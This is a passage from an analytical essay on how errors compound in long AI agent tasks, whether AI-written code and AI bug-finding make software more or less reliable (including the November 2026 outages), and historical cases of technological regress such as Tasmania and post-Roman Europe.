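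The evidence for that conclusion is weaker than it looks. The average appears to include steps taken after an agent has already gone wrong. If so, accuracy would fall even if the chance of going wrong stayed the same at each step, because more and more runs would already be off course. Most of the models were also small or at least a generation old. Mittal's forecast for production work contradicts the law it relies on. Mittal estimates that each step succeeds 61% of the time, which would make success over a hundred steps practically impossible, but projects a success rate of 24%. The collapse over sixteen links is better evidence because it was measured directly, though it concerns one artificial task.

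How quickly success falls also depends on the kind of work. Khanal and colleagues tested ten open models on 396 tasks in 23,392 runs, giving partial credit for unfinished work. From the shortest tasks to the longest, the average score fell from 0.90 to 0.44 in software engineering, but only from 0.74 to 0.71 in document processing. Task length alone would not produce such different results. Adding a memory system, an obvious remedy for agents that lose track, did not improve any model's score on long tasks.

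In Zhao's arithmetic test, the second half of a long chain was hard because of what came before it, which suggests a better remedy. When Zhao presented steps 25 to 48 as a new task and supplied the correct result of step 24, the model's error rate fell back to roughly its level on short chains.

### A million steps without an error

*Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues, 2025) applied this remedy at every step of the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle with three pegs and a stack of disks. The player must move the stack to another peg, one disk at a time, without placing a larger disk on a smaller one. Each extra disk roughly doubles the number of moves. In earlier tests, leading models could usually solve the puzzle with five or six disks, but failed completely as the number grew. The paper used 20 disks, which take 1,048,575 moves.

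Each call to a model produced a single move of the million-move task. The model received a strategy for the puzzle, the current position of the disks and the previous move, but not the rest of the history. It returned the next move and the resulting position, which the system passed to the next call.

At every step, the system made several calls with the same question and counted the answers as votes. Voting continued until one answer led every other by a fixed number of votes, v, whereas von Neumann's machines had taken a simple majority of three.

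The arithmetic is neat. Suppose each vote is right with probability p, and all the wrong votes agree with each other, which is the worst case. Take any sequence of votes that ends with the right answer v ahead, and swap every right vote for a wrong one and every wrong vote for a right one. The new sequence ends with the wrong answer v ahead. The original has exactly v more right votes than wrong ones, so it is (p/(1 − p))ᵛ times as likely as its mirror image. This is true of every such sequence, so the odds that the right answer wins are (p/(1 − p))ᵛ to 1. The chance of getting all n steps right is therefore

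(1 + ((1 − p)/p)ᵛ)⁻ⁿ.

If each answer has a 1 in 1,000 chance of being wrong, accepting the first answer (a lead of one vote) makes the chance of completing a million steps without an error practically zero. Requiring a lead of three votes raises the odds of being right at each step to 999³ to 1, or about a billion to one, so an error-free run of a million steps becomes very likely.

| Lead required | Chance of a perfect run if 0.1% of answers are wrong | Chance of a perfect run if 1% of answers are wrong |
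|---|---|---|
| 1 vote | practically 0 | practically 0 |
| 2 votes | 35% | practically 0 |
| 3 votes | 99.9% | 34% |
| 4 votes | over 99.99% | 99% |

If answers are wrong 0.1% of the time, raising the required lead by one vote lets the system handle a task nearly 1,000 times as long with the same chance of success. The number of votes needed per step grows much more slowly. A lead of three takes slightly more than three votes per step on average, so the whole puzzle needed a little over three million answers. Meyerson and colleagues used GPT-4.1 mini, a small and cheap model, because it made few enough errors for voting to remove them.

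Voting cannot correct a mistake that most of the calls share, just as spare parts cannot prevent a common-cause failure. Meyerson and colleagues reduced this danger by not counting any answer that was in the wrong format or longer than 750 tokens, since a long answer to a simple question usually meant that the model had become confused. Answers longer than about 700 tokens were wrong roughly 10% of the time, compared with about 0.1% for shorter ones.

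Discarding long answers hardly changed the average error rate, because they were rare. It mattered because errors tended to occur at the same steps. If errors had been independent, the first two votes would both have been wrong at no more than one or two steps in the entire run. Without the stricter rules, both were wrong at many more. Even with those rules, one step needed 18 rounds of voting before any answer was far enough ahead.

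The system completed every move correctly, which disproves the claim that a language model with a steady error rate must fail if the task is long enough. LeCun could fairly reply that he was describing a model writing one long answer, and that splitting the task and voting amount to the kind of redesign he had asked for, though this redesign left the model itself unchanged.

### Why the Towers of Hanoi is an easy case

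The puzzle suits this method unusually well. The rules determine what counts as a step. A model needs only the position of the disks and the last move, so the system can discard the rest of the history. The given strategy allows one right move at each step, so identical answers are easy to count. All the steps are about equally difficult, and Meyerson and colleagues could measure the error rate beforehand because they already knew the correct moves. They also supplied the strategy, so the experiment tested whether models could follow a plan, not whether they could make one.

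Open-ended work has few of these features. Part of the skill in redesigning a company's billing software is working out what the steps are. Two good programmers will write different code, so a system cannot simply count matching answers. A decision made in the first week may matter in the tenth, so passing on only a short summary is dangerous. Mittal found that models did worse when they saw only a shortened history of their work. And if the plan is wrong, agents can use voting to complete every step without an error and still deliver something useless.

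METR makes a similar distinction when it chooses its tasks. It would count 1,000 separate one-hour mathematics problems as a one-hour task done 1,000 times, because many people could divide them up. Its long tasks are more like debugging a complicated system, where each repair reveals a new problem. A puzzle that takes a million moves is long in a different sense, and solving it is little evidence that an agent could run a project for a year.

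A great deal of work falls between these extremes, and people can divide it and check it. Programmers run tests after each change, and accountants reconcile their books every month. These checks expose many errors without requiring a vote. Companies complete projects with millions of steps this way, even though their employees make mistakes every day.

### What this means for forecasts

Errors would put a fixed ceiling on task length only if the error rate stopped falling and nobody could correct the errors. Neither is true so far. The 50% horizon, the length of task a model completes half the time, grew from two seconds for GPT-2 to 12 hours for Opus 4.6, an increase of more than 20,000-fold in seven years. If a ceiling exists, it is beyond the lengths that METR's older tasks could measure.

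The evidence does support a lag between when agents can do a task and when they can do it dependably. If the 50% horizon is four to six times the 80% horizon, it must double two to two and a half times before an agent reaches 80% reliability on tasks it now completes half the time. That would take about 14 to 18 months at the old seven-month pace, or 8 to 10 months if horizons double every four months. For 99% reliability, the ratios in the table above imply six to ten doublings, or roughly two to three and a half years at the faster pace. Kwa and colleagues' original trend projected that the 50% horizon would reach one working month between mid-2028 and mid-2031. A forecast of when agents will do a month's work dependably should add the lag to the date the current trend gives.

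This calculation assumes that dependability improves as fast as capability, as it did in METR's data up to 2025. That is much less certain outside tidy tasks. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares extrapolated 80% horizons with figures that OpenAI and Google had published about AI's use in their own work. The extrapolations were 33 times as long as OpenAI's figure and 41 times as long as Google's. At one doubling every four months, that gap is a lag of less than two years. But Naam also reports that OpenAI's figure grew much more slowly than the extrapolation between June and October, and if that continued, the lag would keep growing. Four months is too short to show whether it will, and the extrapolated horizons are estimated from other benchmarks rather than measured.

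Other tests of realistic work also show a gap. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) gave six models tasks from Epoch AI's own work. None met the standard the institute expects of an employee, not even the two that led its capabilities index. In June, METR (2026) tried Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks and could not find an upper limit to the model's abilities. METR still judged the model unlikely to be able to fully and reliably automate research projects lasting several weeks. On an open-ended research task, the model had chosen poor measures of success and prioritized the wrong information.

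Those are errors of judgement, and neither voting nor the ability to complete longer well-defined tasks will necessarily remove them. Developers have made the fastest progress in coding and mathematics, where a computer can check the results and agents can use those checks to catch their own mistakes. The lag is therefore likely to be short for such work and long for choosing a research direction, where the first sign of an error may come months later. In the meantime, people can choose research directions themselves and give agents the work that is quick to check.

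## Whether AI is making software more or less reliable

AI agents now write a large share of new software, and some of what they write is faulty. They also find and repair faults, including many that people left in code years ago. Whether software becomes more reliable depends on how the faults they add compare with the faults they repair.

### The stock of bugs

Suppose programmers add *a* faults a month by writing new code and make *r* repairs a month, each of which removes one fault. Some repairs go wrong, so let *q* be the average number of new faults that a repair adds. The stock of faults then changes each month by

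a + qr − r = a − (1 − q)r.

The stock of faults grows whenever a is greater than (1 − q)r, where a is the number of faults added each month, r is the number of repairs, and q is the share of repairs that are faulty. If one repair in seven is faulty, as Hatton reported, a company that adds 1,000 faults a month needs about 1,167 repairs a month to keep the stock level.

AI speeds up all three flows. If it made coding and repair ten times as fast and left q unchanged, the stock would change ten times as fast but in the same direction. Whether AI changes that direction depends on whether it speeds up repair more than coding, and on whether people in a hurry make worse repairs.

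Faults are also easier to find when there are more of them. If programmers find and repair a fixed share f of the stock each month, the stock eventually settles at

a / ((1 − q)f).

The figures below are invented, but they show how much the balance matters.

| Case | New faults a month | Share repaired each month | New faults per repair | Stock settles at about |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before AI | 1,000 | 2% | 1/7 | 58,000 |
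| Coding and repair both double | 2,000 | 4% | 1/7 | 58,000 |
| Coding triples, repair doubles | 3,000 | 4% | 1/7 | 88,000 |
| The same, with hurried repairs | 3,000 | 4% | 1/2 | 150,000 |
| Coding doubles, repair rises fivefold | 2,000 | 10% | 1/7 | 23,000 |

Adams found at IBM that most software faults almost never cause trouble in ordinary use, so a larger stock of faults need not mean many more failures. But attackers trigger security flaws on purpose, so a flaw that ordinary users would hit once in 5,000 years can cause harm within hours of its discovery. When AI finds such a flaw, the software becomes more dangerous until someone fixes the flaw, even though the number of faults has not changed.

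### Six days in November 2026

On November 12, Microsoft 365, a package of online office software, stopped working for customers around the world. *Recent spate of outages attributed to technical issues* (Deutscher, 2026) reports that the email service was down for nearly a day and that 450 million users lost access to their inboxes.

The next day the FAA grounded all departing flights in the United States for more than four hours. *Tech outages are piling up, and AI is raising the stakes* (Grantham-Philips, Chan and Huamani, 2026) calls this the longest nationwide ground stop in 25 years. The problem affected radio and radar links at more than half of the 22 centres that mainly handle high-altitude traffic. *What we know about what caused the FAA's nationwide ground stop* (Scribner, 2026) reports that about 3,500 aircraft already in the air landed safely. Airlines cancelled more than 12,000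 flights.

The cause became clearer on December 1, when Bryan Bedford, the head of the FAA, testified to Congress. NPR's *FAA head details causes behind November national ground stop* (2026) reports that a technician from the contractor L3Harris tried and failed to install a new router in El Dorado, Arkansas, on October 21. The technician tried again on November 13, unaware that a fault in the main fibre-optic line was preventing the router from configuring itself, and forced the change through. This set off a surge of signals on a backup copper line. The network received about 1,000 connection attempts every four or five seconds, which may have overwhelmed its older equipment.

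Bedford called the preliminary root cause a "bad installation", according to ABC News' *FAA chief says 'bad installation' of router led to nationwide ground stop* (2026). L3Harris instead blamed an incompatibility between two types of router, which a recent change from copper to fibre had made worse. Both accounts could be true. The FAA has since disabled the relevant function on about 60 similar routers.

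On Monday, November 16, JPMorgan Chase customers had trouble using their accounts because of a software bug in the bank's own hardware systems. Bussewitz and Sweet (2026) explain in *A technical issue at JPMorgan Chase triggers online banking delays* that other banks' systems kept working, but their customers had delays sending money to Chase or receiving it from there. The same day, United Airlines lost several applications used by its pilots for a period of 30 minutes, which affected fewer than 150 flights.

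On Tuesday a faulty internal update disrupted several Apple services, and the hotel company Marriott had sign-in problems. The National Security Agency, which intercepts foreign communications, lost an internal network for classified information during scheduled maintenance. A week later, news emerged that hackers had broken into an unclassified CIA system. The government and the companies said they had no evidence that a cyberattack had caused any of the other disruptions.

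### How a repair in July stopped Microsoft 365

Microsoft's preliminary report on the outage is unusually detailed, and Information Age's *Microsoft says months-old bug caused global outage* (2026) quotes much of it. In July, Microsoft had fixed a problem in its gateway servers, which pass traffic between customers and services such as email, but the fix contained a new fault. Under certain heavy loads, many processes on a server would wait for the same locked resource until the server ran out of processing power and memory.

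Microsoft had tested the update under load, but mainly on weaker machines. These had fewer cores, the parts of a processor that work in parallel, and the fault is worse on machines with more cores, according to *Microsoft blames its Microsoft 365 outage on a dormant July bug* (Constantin, 2026). Microsoft gradually released the update worldwide over several weeks, and it ran without trouble for more than three months in all.

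In November, three fairly ordinary conditions coincided:

- About 15 hours before the main outage, Microsoft's messaging service, Teams, ran into trouble and switched automatically to the gateway that also carries email. This increased the load there.
- Nearly 14% of that gateway's server capacity was out of service because of an unrelated problem from the day before.
- Traffic in the United States was at its peak.

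Such conditions can be harmless separately and dangerous together. In a simplified example, 100 servers can each handle 100 units of traffic and normally carry 75. If 14 of them are out of service, the other 86 carry about 87 units each. If traffic rises by 10% while all 100 are working, each carries 82.5. Either situation is safe alone, but if both happen at once, the 86 servers carry about 96 units each, and only four more have to fail before the rest are over their limit. Microsoft's servers had no such exact limit, but a higher load made the fault more likely.

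Automatic rerouting then turned isolated breakdowns into a cascading failure. When a server stopped responding, the system sent its traffic to healthy servers. This works well when only one machine has a fault, but these servers all had the same fault, and the extra load made them more likely to fail too. In under two hours, more than 80% of the servers stopped responding. If total traffic had stayed the same, the rest would have carried about five times their usual load. Microsoft separates its infrastructure into units that should contain such failures, but another problem let this one spread between them.

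It took the engineers about three hours after the first high-priority alert to work out that the load on each working server was rising because so many others were missing, not because overall traffic had risen. Restarting servers did little good because the waiting traffic overwhelmed them again. Companies often end an outage by undoing their latest change, but this fault was months old, and Microsoft's usual tools could not quickly reverse it. Engineers had to write a new update that restored the earlier behaviour.

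The outage resembles one of Perrow's normal accidents, but a load test on newer machines might well have prevented it. It also shows the limits of releasing changes slowly, because three months of good service was little evidence of how the system would handle a combination of loads that had not yet occurred.

### Rushed patches, AI-written code, old equipment or chance

One explanation quickly became popular in Washington: organizations were breaking their own systems by rushing to fix security flaws that AI had found. *Banks and the NSA blame US outages on rushed fixes* (Stanciuc, 2026) describes a Washington Sun report that Wall Street executives and the NSA had privately told members of Congress this. The newspaper relied on three people familiar with the talks.

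Organizations have good reason to install fixes, or patches, quickly. Attackers have similar AI tools and can study a published patch to find the flaw it repairs. Google reported in November that hackers were using AI to do this. An organization that delays a patch to test it remains exposed until the testing is done.

The number of patches has grown. Microsoft's monthly update in October 2026 fixed a record 1,400 or so security flaws, up from about 170 in October 2025. If one fix in 1,000 caused a serious outage, 170 fixes a month would cause one about every six months, and 1,400 would cause one about every three weeks.

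The evidence that patches caused the November outages is much weaker. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, linked the NSA's outage to patches for PHP, a widely used web programming language in which AI had recently helped find serious flaws. He also blamed larger-scale patching for the other outages, but this does not fit what is known about the two largest. Microsoft spent weeks releasing its July fix, so it was hardly a rushed response to an autumn alert. The FAA's outage began with the installation of a router. Chase and Apple have not explained their outages in detail.

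Markwayne Mullin, the homeland security secretary, suggested that AI systems able to write and change code might be contributing to the outages. *Why the internet suddenly broke all at once* (Walker, 2026) describes how this could happen when engineers use AI to produce code faster than reviewers can check it, letting more mistakes through. David Woods, a systems engineer at Ohio State University, complained that organizations were cutting out cross-checks and stress tests. However, nobody has publicly traced any of these outages to AI-written code, and Microsoft denied that AI or agents had caused its outage.

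Old equipment contributed to the FAA's problems. Bedford told Congress that some facilities still used floppy disks and paper slips, and that workers sometimes 3D-printed parts for obsolete machines. But the outage began when the FAA's contractor tried to install newer equipment. Modernization should eventually make air traffic control more reliable, but old and new equipment have to work together during the transition, which creates new risks.

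The outages may also have come close together by chance. This is roughly the view of Mark Giles of Ookla, the company that runs Downdetector, a website where people report problems with online services. According to *‘The whole internet screams at once’* (Gioino, 2026), Downdetector received 6.4 million reports from the United States in the seven days ending November 17, four times as many as in a typical week. Of these, nearly 3.9 million were about Microsoft's outage. Without it, the total would have been about 2.5 million, roughly one and a half times that of a typical week.

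The November week had four large outages, which Downdetector defines as those with more than 50,000 US reports about one company in a day. The average is slightly more than one a week. If large outages happened independently at a rate of 1.2 a week, four or more would occur in about 3% of weeks, or once or twice a year. Two other weeks in the past year, including Christmas week, had even more than four, so outages may cluster somewhat more than chance would predict.

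The month as a whole was ordinary. Walker reports only three major outages in the 30 days ending November 16, compared with a typical five, and Apple's outage came the next day. Excluding the pandemic years, outages in Downdetector's American and British data have fallen since about 2022, much as the Uptime Institute found for data centres. Microsoft is an exception. According to *Microsoft 365 Quarterly Uptime Number Sinks to New Low*, its services were available 99.526% of the time in the first quarter of 2026, months before the November outage. That was the lowest figure Microsoft had published, and is equivalent to about ten hours of complete downtime.

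Downdetector's figures show when users complained, but not what caused the failures, so patches could have caused some of them. Still, patches probably haven't become a leading cause of large outages, because the number of fixes Microsoft releases each month has increased eightfold without a noticeable rise in such outages.

### Studies of defects in AI-written code

Early experiments with AI coding assistants found many security flaws in the code they produced. In 2021 Hammond Pearce and colleagues, mostly at New York University, tested GitHub Copilot in 89 situations where a programmer could easily make a security mistake. About 40% of the 1,689 programs it wrote were vulnerable. The researchers had chosen difficult situations and did not give people the same tasks, so the 40% figure does not show that Copilot was worse than a human programmer.

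Two experiments with human participants gave different results. Neil Perry and colleagues at Stanford gave 47 people security-related programming tasks. Those with an AI assistant wrote less secure code but were more likely to believe that their code was secure. Gustavo Sandoval and colleagues at New York University studied 58 students writing in the programming language C. Students with AI help produced serious security bugs at a rate no more than 10% higher than those without it.

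In 2025 Hao He and colleagues at Carnegie Mellon University compared 807 open-source projects that had adopted Cursor, an AI coding tool, with similar projects that had not. The projects using Cursor produced much more code at first, but the gain soon faded. Warnings from automatic code checkers rose by about 30% and code complexity by about 40%, and both increases lasted. Many such warnings concern code that is hard to maintain but may never cause a failure. Still, the pattern is consistent with faults accumulating because teams add code faster than they clean it up.

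Companies with something to sell paid for several of the best-known comparisons:

- GitHub, which sells Copilot, ran a trial with 202 developers in 2024. Those who used Copilot were about half again as likely to write code that passed all ten tests.
- Veracode, which sells tools for finding security flaws, tested more than 100 models on 80 coding tasks in 2025. The models introduced a known type of security flaw in 45% of cases, and the newer and larger ones did no better on security.
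- CodeRabbit, which sells automated code review, examined 470 proposed changes to open-source software in 2025. It found an average of 10.8 problems in changes written with AI and 6.5 in the others.

Each result suits the company that paid for it. This does not make the results false, but they depend on what each company chose to measure. GitHub counted passed tests, while Veracode looked only for security flaws. CodeRabbit counted problems in proposed changes, many of which programmers could correct before the code reached users.

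Google pays for DORA, a large annual survey of software teams. In the 2024 survey, a 25% increase in AI adoption was associated with an estimated 7.2% fall in the stability of software delivery, which reflects how often new releases fail or need urgent repair. In 2025, about 90% of the nearly 5,000 respondents used AI at work. Teams that used AI more now delivered software faster, but their delivery was still less stable. Google sells AI coding tools, so it had no commercial reason to want this result. However, the survey cannot show that AI caused the instability, because teams under pressure might both use more AI and release software less carefully.

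All of these studies used models from 2025 or earlier. Current models are far more capable, so the defect rates found in the studies are probably too high for today's AI. But even if the code is better, the number of new faults can still rise if people produce much more of it. For example, if a team doubles its output and the number of faults per line falls by a third, it adds a third more faults than before.

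### Finding flaws and proving code correct

AI has also greatly increased the number of faults people can find. Deutscher reports that leading models have discovered thousands of security flaws in a few months. In November, the security startup Calif used AI to help uncover a flaw in Java, a programming language that many large companies rely on. Oracle, which owns Java, released an update, and US authorities urged organizations to install it.

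In an August 2025 competition run by DARPA, the US military's research agency, teams used AI systems they had built to find and fix flaws in widely used open-source programs without human help. Together, the systems found 54 of the 63 flaws that the organizers had planted and repaired 43. They also found 18 flaws that the organizers had not planted. The average task cost about $152.

Repair lagged behind discovery in that competition, and it may still. Justin Cappos, a security researcher at New York University, told Grantham-Philips and colleagues that AI is better at exploiting bugs than at patching them. If so, AI would initially make software less secure, because attackers could exploit newly found flaws before the software's owners repaired them.

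The increase from 170 to 1,400 fixes a month could still be good news in the long run, because it measures repairs rather than remaining flaws. If AI is mostly finding flaws from earlier years, the number of fixes should fall once programmers have cleared the backlog, but it should stay high if programmers and AI are adding new flaws just as quickly. Knowing when each flaw entered the code would help distinguish these cases much sooner.

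AI could also prevent faults by writing code along with a mathematical proof that the code meets its specification. In September 2025, Sergiu Bursuc and colleagues published a set of 12,504 formal specifications and tested how often language models could write code that provably satisfied them. The models succeeded on 82% of the problems in Dafny, a language designed for such proofs, but only 44% in a version of Rust and 27% in Lean. An automatic checker verified every proof, so code that only looked right did not count as a success.

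These problems were much smaller than an operating system, but the results suggest that proofs may become practical for much more software. That could reduce the number of new faults, although someone would still have to write the right specifications.

The fault at Microsoft shows why that is difficult. It made the servers too slow, and a proof that a program always gives the right answer may not guarantee that it runs quickly. Engineers would have had to specify how the servers should perform with many cores under heavy load, which is close to the condition their tests missed. At the FAA, a proof about the router's software would not have repaired the fibre-optic line or stopped the technician from forcing the change through.

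### What the outages did to progress

The outages were too short to reverse technological progress. The longest lasted about a day, though airlines needed several more days to move crews and aircraft back into place.

Even a generous estimate of the largest loss is small. Suppose all 450 million users of Microsoft's email service had lost a full day of work. They would equal about an eighth of the world's workers, and a day is about one-250th of a working year. Even if each produced three times as much as the average worker, the loss would be only 0.15% of a year's world output. Many could have used the telephone, worked on something else or caught up later.

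The loss was also temporary. Microsoft's outage stopped people from using its services, but it left the servers and the engineers' skills intact, so nobody had to rebuild lost capability.

There is little sign that the outages slowed AI development. They did not damage the factories that make AI chips or the data centres that train AI models. Microsoft's AI assistant, Copilot, failed along with its email, but this interrupted the use of a finished product.

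It is too soon to measure any effect on investment, but the Trump administration immediately responded by asking for more money for air traffic control. Days before the ground stop, it was seeking $30 billion to modernize the system. Afterwards it raised the request to $50 billion. Members of Congress questioned the increase, partly because the FAA had not yet used billions from an earlier $12.5 billion allocation.

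The growing work of finding, testing and installing patches may slow progress more than the outages did. Urgent repairs take programmers away from new products, unless AI does enough of the repairs. If the work keeps growing faster than AI can take it over, the result will look more like Lanier's "planet of helpdesks" than a collapse.

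## Whether breakdowns have reversed technological progress before

The outages of November 2026 left the machines intact, and their operators still knew how to run them. Some earlier societies lost the knowledge of techniques they had once used, which economists call technological regress. The two best-known cases are Tasmania, where the evidence is disputed, and the western Roman Empire, where it is much stronger.

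### Tasmania

People walked to Tasmania from mainland Australia about 34,000 years ago. Between 12,000 and 10,000 years ago the sea flooded the land bridge and left them isolated until Europeans arrived. In *Demography and Cultural Evolution*, the anthropologist Joseph Henrich (2004) estimated that their toolkit had about 24 items at European contact. Aboriginal people on the mainland had almost all of these and hundreds more, including boomerangs, nets and spear-throwers.

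Bone tools are the clearest loss. At Rocky Cape in Tasmania, archaeologists found three stone tools for every bone tool from 7,000 years ago, and fifteen for every one from 4,000 years ago. Bone tools disappeared from the record about 3,500 years ago. Fish bones had disappeared a few centuries earlier, and European visitors later wrote that Tasmanians were disgusted by the idea of eating fish.

Henrich explained the losses with a model of learning. Everyone tries to copy the most skilled person in the previous generation. Most do worse, but a few do better through luck or experiment. Let α be how far a typical copy falls short, β how widely the copies vary, and N the number of people learning from one another. The average skill then changes in each generation by

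−α + β(0.577 + ln N).

The first term is the loss from imperfect copying. The second is the gain from having more people, one of whom may turn out exceptionally good and become the next model to copy. Skill declines if the population is smaller than

N* = e^(α/β − 0.577).

Suppose a simple skill has an α five times its β, and a hard one has an α nine times its β. The simple skill needs about 83 learners to survive and the hard one about 4,550, so a population of 10,000 can keep both. If rising seas leave only 1,000 people in contact, those people keep improving the simple skill but gradually lose the hard one.

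Vaesen, Collard and colleagues (2016), in *Population size does not explain past changes in cultural complexity*, rejected both the model and the Tasmanian example. They argued that bone points are the only tool Tasmanians are known to have given up, and that making one is easy because it only requires breaking a long bone and rubbing the end on something rough. Tasmanians went on making baskets, seaworthy bark canoes and waterproof shelters, all of which are harder to make. Vaesen and colleagues also found eight studies that tested population size against at least one other explanation, and only two of them found the predicted effect. If children learn only from their parents, the model predicts no effect of population size.

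Henrich, Boyd and colleagues replied in *Understanding cumulative cultural evolution* that people do not learn only from their parents. If people copy the best person even occasionally, the population threshold stays the same and change is only slower. They also argued that the negative studies counted the wrong people, because a small group that exchanges ideas with its neighbours belongs to a larger population of learners than a census would suggest.

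Laboratory results conflict too. Henrich and colleagues cite experiments in which larger groups developed better skills. In *Increasing population size can inhibit cumulative cultural evolution*, paper planes improved over the generations when people could study one earlier plane, but not when they could study two or four, perhaps because they had too much to remember.

The mechanism is plausible, but Tasmania is weak evidence for it. Henrich himself reported a suggestion that the fish bones came from seals' stomachs, in which case Tasmanians may never have fished. They may also never have had many of the other missing tools. In their reply to Vaesen, Henrich and colleagues left the Tasmanian evidence for a separate paper.

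### The western Roman Empire

The evidence from Rome is much better because Romans left so much broken pottery. In *The Fall of Rome* (Oxford University Press, 2005), the historian and archaeologist Bryan Ward-Perkins describes a peasant in northern Italy who might eat from dishes made near Naples, store liquids in a North African jar and sleep under a tiled roof. Roman workshops made good, standardized pottery in huge quantities, and poor people could afford it.

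Between the fifth and seventh centuries most of this disappeared from the West. Ward-Perkins writes that potters in Britain stopped using the wheel, and that most of their pottery was crumbly and impractical. Northern Italy kept some wheel-made pottery, but by the seventh century the usual vessel was a simple round cooking pot, whereas Roman households had owned jugs, plates, serving dishes and casseroles. He thinks the West did not return to the Roman standard until perhaps the fourteenth century, about 800 years later.

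Other evidence supports this. *The end of the world as they knew it* (Kingsley 2005), a review of the book, reports that the average height of cattle fell from 120 to 112 centimetres and that population may have dropped to between a quarter and a half of its Roman level. In eighth-century Italy, only about 14% of the laymen who witnessed charters could sign their names.

Many historians prefer to call this period a transformation, and collapse did benefit some people. According to an essay in Aeon, peasants could escape heavy taxes and forced labour when a state fell, and historians usually see collapse from the elite's point of view. The pottery is a good answer to that objection because it shows what ordinary households owned. Their dishes were worse after Rome fell, even though peasants may have been freer.

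Builders lost techniques as well. Roman engineers used volcanic ash to make a cement that hardened under water. *Technological progress and regress in pre-industrial times* (Aiyar, Dalgaard and Moav, 2008) reports that Europeans relearned how to make it only in the early thirteenth century. Other writers date the return of concrete to 1824, when an English bricklayer patented Portland cement. That was a new material, so the earlier date is a better measure of recovery. Medieval masons never stopped using mortar, and part of their difficulty may have been obtaining the ash.

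The decline was also regional. The eastern half of the empire survived for another thousand years, and scholars in the Islamic world preserved Greek medicine that western Europe had forgotten. While western Europe was still recovering, people in Song China were using movable type, blast furnaces and the magnetic compass. Even in the West, some technologies recovered long before pottery did. Archaeologists' finds of Roman watermills peak in the second and third centuries, but the Domesday Book survey of 1086 listed about 6,000 mills in England.

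### How a society forgets a technique

Aiyar and colleagues wanted to explain why a temporary shock can cause a loss of knowledge that lasts for centuries. In most economic models, knowledge can stop growing but never shrinks. Their model also assumes that in pre-industrial life every technique had a fixed cost and people taught their children only the techniques they used.

If a tile kiln costs 100 coins a year to run, however many tiles it makes, and earns one coin a year from each nearby household, it makes a profit of 50 coins a year with 150 households. If an epidemic leaves 80 households, the kiln loses 20 coins a year, so the owner closes it, takes up farming and teaches the children to farm. Two generations later there are 150 households again and a kiln would be profitable, but nobody knows how to build or fire one.

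Losing techniques also slows the population's recovery, because the same land then feeds fewer people, and a smaller population makes fewer techniques worth using. Aiyar and colleagues cite a study of 186 indigenous cultures by Matthew Baker, which estimated that a 10% rise in population density raises technology by 5%, and that a 10% rise in technology supports 7% more people. If the same figures applied to a decline, a 10% fall in population would cut technology by 5%, which would cut population by another 3.5%, and so on. Each round would be smaller than the one before, so the decline would level off after a total fall in population of about 15%.

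The model fits Rome well, because the population fell and trade shrank. The paper also applies it to Easter Island, where it says a population collapse, probably after an ecological disaster, made people forget how to move their giant statues. That example is doubtful. Aeon's essay says the islanders lived sustainably until colonialism and disease devastated them in the nineteenth century, leaving 111 people by 1877.

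Modern societies have protections that the model leaves out. Before printing and widespread literacy, most technical knowledge existed only in the heads of the people who used it. An engineer today can learn from a book about a machine that nobody has built for fifty years. Aiyar and colleagues therefore offer their theory as an account of pre-industrial times.

### Local losses and global survival

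Almost every loss of this kind has been local. In 2011 the writer Kevin Kelly claimed that no kind of technology had ever gone extinct worldwide, and readers who tried to prove him wrong kept finding that someone still made the thing they had named. The essay *Technically Lost* examines dozens of candidates. Nearly all are myths, things people could still make, or techniques that were later recovered or surpassed. Nobody knows the exact recipe for Greek fire, the Byzantine navy's incendiary weapon, but modern armies have more destructive weapons. The essay lists only one technology as truly lost and still unequalled, an early electronic machine for composing music.

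Recovery has often been slow, though, as the cases below show.

| Technique | Who lost it | Time until recovery |
|---|---|---|
| Bone tools | Tasmanians | None in about 3,500 years |
| Large-scale urban sanitation | Cities of the Indus Valley | About 2,500 years, and then in Rome |
| High-quality mass-produced pottery | Western Europe | About 800 years |
| Cement that hardens under water | Western Europe | 700 to 800 years |
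| Citrus juice against scurvy | Britain's Royal Navy | About 50 years |
| Fogbank, a material in nuclear warheads | United States | Less than 20 years |

Some apparent losses of technology were sensible choices. People in the medieval Middle East largely gave up wheeled vehicles for more than a thousand years, mainly because camels carried goods more cheaply and did not need roads. Like the disappearance of the horse-drawn bus, this change should not count as technological regress.

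A list of lost technologies also leaves out any that everyone has forgotten. Between the ninth and fourteenth centuries, craftsmen in the Middle East printed texts from tin plates. People forgot this industry so completely that historians rediscovered it only recently, and there may be other lost technologies that nobody has rediscovered.

*Was the Wealth of Nations Determined in 1000 B.C.?* (Easterly, Comin and Gong, 2007) scores the technology used in the territory of more than 100 modern countries in 1000 BC, AD 0 and AD 1500. Korea in 1000 BC, for instance, is credited with farming, pottery, metalwork and pack animals, but not with vehicles or writing. Regions that were ahead in 1000 BC tended to be ahead at both later dates, and their modern successors tend to be richer. The scores from 1500 have the strongest link with present incomes.

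This suggests that wars, plagues and fallen empires rarely turned an advanced region into one of the least advanced for good. But the data are too coarse to show much about regress. Easterly and colleagues recorded whether anyone in a territory used a technique, not how many people did, so a region that went from a thousand watermills to ten would keep the same score. The dates also skip most of the relevant history, since Rome reached its height, fell and was largely overtaken between the second date and the third.

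### The Depression and the world wars

No industrial society has yet gone through anything like the end of Roman Britain. The worst interruptions since 1900 were the Great Depression and the two world wars, and technology kept improving through all three.

American output per person fell by more than a quarter between 1929 and 1933 and did not clearly pass its old level until 1939. Yet the economic historian Alexander Field argued in 2003 that the 1930s were the most technologically progressive decade of the century in the United States. By his calculation, total factor productivity (output per combined unit of labour and capital) grew 2.3% a year from 1929 to 1941, compared with 2.0% in the 1920s and 1.9% in the long boom from 1948 to 1973. On his figures, the same workers and equipment could produce about 32% more in 1941 than in 1929.

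Field credited new roads and trucking, along with industrial research. American manufacturers employed about 11,000 scientists and engineers in research in 1933 and about 28,000 in 1940. DuPont's chemists developed nylon and neoprene in the 1930s. Some companies learned to manage with less. In 1941 the railways carried slightly more freight than in 1929 with about a third fewer workers.

The ranking is open to challenge. Measured productivity falls in a slump because factories are underused, so the result depends on comparing years with similar levels of business activity. The year 1941 may not be a fair comparison because the country was already rearming. Gerben Bakker, Nicholas Crafts and Pieter Woltjer later recalculated the figures with better data on workers' skills and found substantial progress in the 1930s, but not the century's fastest growth. Progress could continue because a financial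 breakdown can put millions of people out of work without erasing technical knowledge.

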